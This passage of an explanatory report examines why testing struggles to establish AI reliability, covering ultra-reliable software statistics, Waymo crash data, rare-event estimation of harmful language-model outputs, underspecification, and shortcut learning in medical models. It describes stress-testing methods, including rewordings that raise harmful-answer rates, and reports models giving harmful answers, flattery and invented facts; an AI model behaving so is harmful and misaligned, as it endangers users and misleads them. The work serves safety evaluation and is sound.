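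In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. A single unit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

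Tests can sometimes run faster than real life. A system that makes one decision a day, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per decision, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Butler and Finelli thought this would help little with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. They also pointed out that someone has to determine whether each output is right. Checking outputs is the more serious obstacle for machine learning, because labelling three million photographs correctly takes far more work than running a classifier on them.

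Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement for a flight-control system, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw a milder case of diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. Returns diminish because frequent faults show up first, and repairing the rarer ones that remain helps less.

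A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and testing can build confidence in the repaired version only by running it for a long time without failure. The same concern applies each time developers retrain a machine learning model.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should believe after a run with no failures. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. If the system has run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours is then

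$$\Pr(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers' prior knowledge counts as evidence, but find it too weak to make up for the limits of testing. Engineers know who built the system and how, and they may have proofs about its design. If a team's method has met the requirement on all ten of its previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of doing so on the next, far below the confidence an aircraft needs. A proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining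 several sources of evidence helps, but not dramatically. If an observer can test a system for only a thousand hours but wants an even chance that it will run for a million without failure, they must more or less believe that it will before the test begins.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most demanding safety class, but also notes that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

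### Driverless cars

Road deaths are another rare failure with an enormous number of trials. In 2013, American drivers covered nearly three trillion miles, with 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

| What the miles would show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
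|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row is 3 divided by the human rate, using the rule of three. The middle row is much larger because measuring any rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them.

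At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo's safety data page compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95%. The published figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small count, but the upper end of its exact 95% interval is only 8.8, so chance alone cannot explain the difference.

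These are the company's own figures, although it publishes the underlying data. Outside researchers found a similar pattern in a smaller comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a July 2026 article from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a police report and 81% fewer crashes with injuries over about 50 million driverless miles. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin. But the Austin cars drove only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, and one or two crashes would decide the result over that distance.

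Empty cars complicate the comparison, since nobody inside can be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied crashes reported to the US road safety regulator from 2021 to 2024. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty vehicles probably explain less of Waymo's overall result, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82% less frequent than for human drivers.

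There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars are better than human drivers at avoiding common crashes on surface streets in the cities studied. The evidence does not cover motorways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison, or snow, which is rare in those cities. It also does not cover most other companies, because few publish their mileage, as Jang notes.

Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries, and explains that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. Its mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's table, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. With no deaths, the upper bound on the driverless death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human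 rate. With one death, it would be 1.75.

Waymo may not need 11 billion miles to show an improvement in deaths per mile, because Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes that the cars are only 20% safer. If the cars had 80% fewer deaths per mile than the national average, an exact calculation gives a better than 80% chance of showing an improvement after about 580 million miles, roughly twice the present total. The number of miles needed could be higher or lower, since the national rate includes motorways and country roads that Waymo's comparison leaves out.

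By then the cars will be running different software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's view that Kalra and Paddock are right about what mileage alone can establish, but that their inference assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each. The total is good evidence about the fleet's past record, but it is evidence about the latest release only to the extent that the update has not introduced a new and rare way to kill someone. To catch such failures, Waymo relies on separate checks before each release.

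## Can a rare failure's rate be estimated from a small test?

Counting failures records only whether each output failed, so a model that nearly failed gets the same result as one that was never close. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Two methods need fewer trials but make more assumptions. Extrapolation measures how close each test query came to causing a failure, then projects the trend to a larger number of queries. Importance sampling tests an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration.

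### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same query can get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that an output sampled for it shows the behaviour in question. This probability can be above zero even if the query has never produced a failure.

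The forecast concerns the riskiest queries, since much of the danger often comes from a few of them. Let p_n be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries gives a fair idea of p_100 and a rough one of p_1,000, but it contains no direct observation of p_100,000. To get there, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

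The score rises with p, and taking logarithms twice spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all be crowded near zero. The reason for this particular transformation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the type called Gumbel, partly by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training. If they are right, the share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ falls exponentially in the tail, so its logarithm is a straight line:

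$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a<0$$

They estimate a and b by fitting a least-squares line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S equal to 1/n then gives the forecast score for the riskiest of n queries, and reversing the transformation turns it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

For a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. As the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. A tester who drew one output for each of the 1,000 test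 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

The same line can also be used to predict how often a query's elicitation probability will exceed a chosen threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one failure if each of n queries gets a single output. That chance can be high even when no single query is very risky.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used a test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set. They tested two Anthropic models from 2024 and the base versions of both. To avoid sampling millions of answers, they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed sentence containing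 the harmful information directly from the model's word probabilities.

The method was compared with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the ten highest. An error of one power of ten means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query | 1.7 powers of ten | 2.4 powers of ten |
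| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for how often queries exceed a threshold | 0.8 powers of ten | 3.7 powers of ten |

The tail method's forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But its average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten (a factor of 1,000) on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error in absolute terms was below 0.02. A single forecast is therefore weak evidence about a particular danger, even though the method does well across many forecasts.

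Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure developers. The log-normal baseline made low forecasts more than twice as often. It uses the bulk of the queries to predict the extreme ones, and typical queries turned out to be poor predictors of the riskiest.

A model can give the same harmful information in many different sentences, so the team also ran a smaller experiment with sampled outputs. They drew 100 to 500 outputs per query for 10,000 queries and checked each output for a keyword that indicated the harmful information. In some cases, no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a deployment query did. The forecast correctly exceeded 50% in three quarters of those cases.

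### Importance sampling

Suppose a model produces output x with probability P(x), and h(x) is 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate μ is the sum of P(x) over all failures. Let Q(x) be the probability that some other model produces x. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over the other model's outputs:

$$\mu = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)\right]$$

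A tester can therefore estimate the failure rate under P by drawing N outputs from Q, weighting each failure by P(x)/Q(x), and dividing the sum of the weights by N. A failure that is a thousand times as likely under Q as under P has a weight of 1/1000. The estimate is unbiased as long as Q can produce every failure that P can.

Suppose a model can fail only by giving harmful answer A or harmful answer B, and its total failure rate is one in 10,000. The table shows what a tester would expect in 500 outputs from an altered model.

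| | Original model, P | Altered model, Q | Weight, P/Q | Expected number in 500 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Answer B | 0.00008 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Harmless answers | 0.9999 | 0.88 | not needed | 440 | 0 |

The total weight of the failures is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. The numbers of A and B vary from run to run, so the estimate has a standard error of about 25% of the true rate. An equally precise estimate from the original model would need about 159,000 outputs, and a sample of 500 outputs from that model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

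Researchers applied these ideas to simulated robots and image classifiers before language models. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that typically fell about once in 110,000 attempts to stand. These falls were too rare to train a predictor on, so they used falls from earlier in the humanoid's training, when it fell more often. They then used the predictor to choose difficult starting positions. This cut the number of attempts needed to find a fall by a factor of 3,100, and the number needed to find a crash in a driving simulator by a factor of 198. The predictor could also guide importance sampling, which used the falls to estimate the failure rate. The speedup depends on the finished agent's failures being related to those of its earlier versions.

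In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) measured robustness as the probability of an error under a stated distribution of inputs, such as all small changes to an image with equal probability. They estimated it with a technique called multilevel splitting. They scored how close each input came to causing an error, kept the closest ones, varied those at random, and repeated the process with a stricter cut-off. This replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. For example, if an input must pass nine cut-offs and has a one in ten chance of passing each after passing the last, its chance of passing all nine is one in a billion.

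In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random input text would lead small language models to give a chosen word, or piece of a word, as their top prediction. On average, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activations. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest words, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. The activation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, which may be preferable if missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

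### What 10,000 answers to the same question reveal

These earlier studies varied the input, but Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, fixed the query and studied the random variation in the model's answers. They began with ordinary sampling on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, which are openly harmful requests with no trick to get around the model's training. For each query, they compared each model's single most predictable answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers, and used an automated judge to decide which were harmful.

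| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one output each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of queries for which at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful, not the share of all answers that were harmful. A test with one answer per query missed nearly all of these queries.

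Sampling 10,000 answers per query required more than three million outputs for each model. Angell and colleagues then tried importance sampling, using an altered copy of each model that gave harmful answers more readily. They kept the copy close enough to the original that the importance weights didn't become too uneven. A language model assigns a probability to every word it produces, so the team could multiply these to get the exact probability of each answer under the original model, P(x), and under the copy, Q(x). Their estimates generally agreed with ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, though the team tested only 20 questions for each.

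Estimates that take less compute made it practical to study how much the wording of a query matters. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 queries, none meant to trick the target model. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often differed by several powers of ten between wordings of the same query. For one query to Phi-4, it was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

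Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates will exaggerate a difference, so the team also checked the result with ordinary sampling. They drew 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each version of 100 queries. At least one answer was harmful for 11% of the queries with the original wording and 61% with the worst rewordings.

### What can go wrong with the estimates

Extrapolating the tail from ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test. In the simplified example, if the top value had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.03% instead of 1.7%. A line fitted to ten points is steadier than one fitted to two, but Jones and colleagues still found that their forecasts were sensitive to the choice of test set.

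They also tested forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). That is nearly 28,000 times the size of the largest deployment set in the main forecasts.

A larger set of queries may also include new kinds of failure that don't follow the trend in the small test. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of not including the trick, and its ten highest scores would then not reflect it.

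The method is unbiased, but it will usually give an estimate that is far too low if the altered model rarely produces one of the failures. Suppose the altered model in the table gave answer B with probability 0.00001 instead of 0.02. In 99.5% of tests with 500 outputs, B would never appear, and the estimate would be about a fifth of the true rate. In the remaining tests, a single B would raise the estimate to about 160 times the true rate. Testers who saw no B could not tell from the sample that their estimate was too low, since every failure they saw would be an A with the same modest weight.

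In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally, that a tester cannot use the observed weights to confirm that the sampling model covers failures it never produced. Good coverage is harder for long answers because the weight is a product over all the words. If P exceeds Q by 5% at each of 100 words, the final weight is about 131.

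Very low estimates are also difficult to check independently. Yang and colleagues note that Angell's team compared their results with ordinary sampling only down to rates of about one in 10,000. Some estimates in the rewording experiment were far lower, including one of five in a trillion. Yang and colleagues checked their own method down to one in a billion by using simple events, such as a particular word appearing in the output, whose true probability they could calculate another way. For a small model, they used 38,400 outputs to train the altered version and then 128 outputs for each estimate. For the rarest words, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability. Importance sampling can therefore estimate such low rates, but harmful behaviour is much harder to define and check than the presence of a word.

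Liu and colleagues retested the Angell method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. Its estimates were off by 31% for a category of harm with a measured rate of 2.6%, by 44% for one with a rate of 3.8%, and by 129% for one with a rate of 0.25%. Ordinary sampling with the same number of outputs would have had standard errors of about 19%, 16% and 62%, so importance sampling offered no advantage for failures this common. Liu and colleagues were comparing it with their own method and repeated each test only five times, which is reason for some caution about the exact errors.

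Their alternative draws every word from the original model. At intervals, it copies the unfinished answers that look most likely to become harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the answers' weights to compensate. Its errors were 14% to 26% in the same three categories.

They also tested the effect of changing what counts as a failure after the samples have been collected. They first estimated how often a small story-writing model would produce a highly toxic story, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The Angell method's error rose from 3% to 58%. The new estimate was too low because the method's altered model had generated mostly the most toxic stories and too few of the milder ones that now counted. The best versions of the alternative had errors within about 2%.

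Even rare mistakes by the judge can distort the estimate. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 harmless answers is 63%. A perfectly safe model sampled 10,000 times per query could therefore appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of queries. The judge in Angell's experiments probably did not spread its errors so evenly, since a plain refusal is easy to recognise, but the right-hand column of the table is still very sensitive to rare false alarms. A judge that misses harmful answers causes the opposite error. Importance sampling corrects neither, because the judge determines h(x). To show that a judge's false alarm rate is below one in 10,000, people would have to label about 30,000 answers as harmless, and the judge would have to flag none of them.

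Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they ensured this in their experiments by drawing both from the same pool. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen queries. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 rewordings to the test and 70% to deployment. Nearly every original query would then have had wordings in both sets, so the unseen queries were mostly new wordings of queries already in the test.

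Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release. That may work well for ordinary users, but the researchers acknowledge that attackers can adapt their queries to the model and that people may start using it in new ways.

Importance sampling can correct for an altered model because the original model supplies the exact probability of each answer. Nobody can similarly calculate how likely people are to ask each question. In the Phi-4 example, if one user in 1,000 chose the worst wording and the rest used the original, the overall rate of harmful answers would be about 200 times the rate for the original wording. Both methods reduce the testing needed to estimate a failure rate for a given mix of queries, but testers still have to choose the mix.

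## Why do models with equal test scores behave differently in use?

Even if a test set has the right mix of inputs and enough of them, many different models can get the same score on it. Training a large neural network means searching for parameters that give a low error, and a vast number of parameter settings give nearly the same error on both the training and the test data. Which one training finds depends partly on the random seed, a usually arbitrary number that determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples.

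D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The tied models form the set

$$\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon = \left\{ f : R_P(f) \le \min_{f'} R_P(f') + \varepsilon \right\}$$

where ε is a difference in error too small to matter. Two models that each err on 1% of P are both right on at least 98% of it, so they can differ very little there. On inputs that P never produces, they could disagree every time. Unlike overfitting, this problem does not lower the test score.

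D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with the SIR model, a standard description of an epidemic that involves no neural network. Its two parameters are β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average length of an infection in days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows as

$$I(t) \approx I(0)\, e^{(\beta - 1/D)\,t}$$

Data from the first weeks therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. Suppose that difference is 0.1 per day, so that cases double each week. Infections of 5 days with β = 0.30 fit the data, and so do infections of 20 days with β = 0.15. Both versions would also do equally well on held-out days from the same weeks. But the largest share of the population infected at any one time is

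$$1 - \frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

which is 6% in the first case and 30% in the second. If a computer fits the parameters by gradual adjustment, its forecast of the peak can depend on the values it started from.

### Retraining with a different seed

In the paper's main experiments, the team looked for the same effect in real networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images, and finished its training 30 times, varying the seed and the final layer's starting values. They then compared the copies on ordinary ImageNet test images, distorted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places.

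| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores were more than twenty times as spread out on pixelated ones. If that spread is roughly bell-shaped, about 95% of copies would score between 15% and 25% on pixelated images. All the copies were tested on the same images, so the differences in their scores came from the random seed.

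The seed mattered much less on ObjectNet, where all the ResNet-50 copies lost nearly the same amount, about 50 points. Underspecification explains differences between models with equal test scores, so it does not account for a loss they all share. More pretraining did not reliably remove the differences between copies. BiT's copies were closer together than ResNet-50's on pixelated images and further apart on images with altered contrast, though ResNet-50 did so poorly on the altered-contrast images that its scores had little room to vary.

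The team found similar behaviour in medical models. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing the seed. The networks had similar scores on photographs from the types of camera in the training data, but their scores varied more on a new type. Ten classifiers of skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy on particular skin types depended on the seed. With only ten models in each experiment, these results are better evidence that the spread exists than of how large it is.

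In a third medical case, researchers trained models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. They varied the random seed and the type of network unit, then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing some laboratory tests. Models with similar scores on the unaltered records responded differently to these changes, and the same patient could trigger a warning from one model but not another.

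For language, the team trained BERT, a 2018 language model, from scratch five times and then adapted each version to its final tasks with 20 different random seeds. The resulting 100 models scored similarly on the standard tests but differed in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women, for example when judging whether a sentence about a nurse meant the same as one about a woman. Part of the difference came from the first stage of training. A company that adapts someone else's pretrained model may therefore get associations that arose by chance in that stage, and it can't undo them by changing its own seed.

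These networks are now old, so the spread in 2020 is a poor guide to the spread in a current model. A developer can measure the current spread by training several copies of the model, but this is expensive for the largest models.

### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Models with equal test scores can also use different input features. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not everywhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels. If most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, the model may identify the animal by the ground it stands on.

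Suppose that 95% of the cows in the training and test images stand on grass, and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A model that identifies the animal only by the ground scores 95% on the test set. A second model that uses only the animal's shape, and is right 95% of the time on any ground, gets the same score. If both models are then used in a place where 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the shape model still scores 95%, but the ground model scores 5%.

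Only the exceptions in the original test could have revealed the difference. The ground model is right on all 9,500 images with the usual ground, as a perfect model would be, and wrong on all 500 others, where the shape model makes only about 25 errors. If someone had labelled the ground in each image, ten exceptions would have been enough to expose the ground model. Without those labels, a tester sees only two equal scores. A larger test set from the same distribution would contain more exceptions, but the scores would still be equal. If the ground matched the animal in every image, no test set from that distribution, however large, could distinguish the ground model from a perfect one.

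The wrong model can even score higher on the test. If shape is harder to judge and the shape model is right only 90% of the time, the ground model scores five points higher.

A model's reliance on several cues is harder to detect than its reliance on one. Suppose a model ignores the animal and takes a majority vote of three cues, such as the ground, the light and the camera angle. Each cue matches the animal 95% of the time, independently of the others, so the model scores 99.3%. A tester who checks only the images with the wrong ground will still find 90% accuracy, because the other two cues usually outvote the ground. If all three relations are reversed, so that each cue matches the animal only 5% of the time, the model scores 0.7%.

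Waterbirds, a standard research dataset, has almost the same proportions as the cow example. It shows land birds and water birds against land or water, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained one classifier in the ordinary way and another with all four combinations of bird and background appearing equally often.

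| | Training images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 77.8% | 89.7% |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 57.3% | 85.8% |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| Average on the Waterbirds test set | | 85.8% | 92.3% |
| Average with the training data's mix | | 97.0% | 95.3% |

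The Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of each bird on each background, so the balanced classifier scores higher on it. The last row reweights the same four accuracies by the training counts to give the expected score on an ordinary held-out test set. With that mix, the ordinary classifier scores 1.7 points higher, and a developer would choose the one that misses 43% of water birds on land. Kumar used one dataset and one training run for each method, so the exact gaps are uncertain. This reversal doesn't always happen, and Stanford HAI notes that on many image benchmarks the models with better ordinary scores also do better on shifted data.

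### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

A hospital's X-rays can contain cues that a doctor would not think to use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% at Indiana University's network.

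A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems combined, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each system, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. A model can raise its pooled score by recognising the hospital, because a random patient with pneumonia very probably came from Mount Sinai. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Recognising the hospital doesn't help a doctor, who already knows which hospital the patient is in.

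Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. Hiding the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

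The drop at Indiana could have had other causes. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The labels differed too, since Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. To isolate the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two systems changed.

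| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, the network scored about the same at home and in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the home score rose and the Indiana score fell. The rise is clear, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Either way, a developer comparing the five home scores would have ranked the balanced network last, although it scored highest in Indiana.

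These were research models for a simulated screening task, and they did not always do worse at a new hospital. Networks trained on Mount Sinai or NIH data alone did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital they were trained on, within wide margins of error. Models can also learn shortcuts within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department ones in all 6,254 images. The two departments used different manufacturers' machines and had different pneumonia rates. Zech and colleagues also point out that some shortcuts exist at every hospital. If sicker patients get portable X-rays everywhere, a model that recognises portable machines will pass a test at a new hospital and still be of little use.

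### What went wrong with the sepsis model?

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis during the rest of their stay.

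The two AUCs measured different things, so the difference between them is not clear evidence of another shortcut that stopped working at a new hospital. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of them, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

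A shortcut may still have contributed to the first version's poor results. That version took antibiotic orders as an input, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) name as a possible cause in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Antibiotics are good evidence that a patient has an infection, but doctors who have just ordered them don't need a warning. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version.

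*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lets us examine these causes one at a time for the second version. The study ran the model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, so its warnings could not influence treatment. Every row below is for the same model.

| Patients | Definition of sepsis | Predictions counted | AUC |
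|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sepsis-3, common in research | All | 0.89 |
| All | Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | All | 0.85 |
| All | SEP-1, for hospital quality reporting | All | 0.94 |
| Admitted through the emergency department | Sepsis-3 | All | 0.75 |
| All | Sepsis-3 | Before the first lactate test order | 0.75 |

Changing only the label moved the AUC by up to nine points, while changing only the patients moved it by 14. In about two thirds of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home. Very few of these patients had sepsis, so the model could get a high overall score largely by giving them low risks. Predicting sepsis was harder among patients ill enough to stay.

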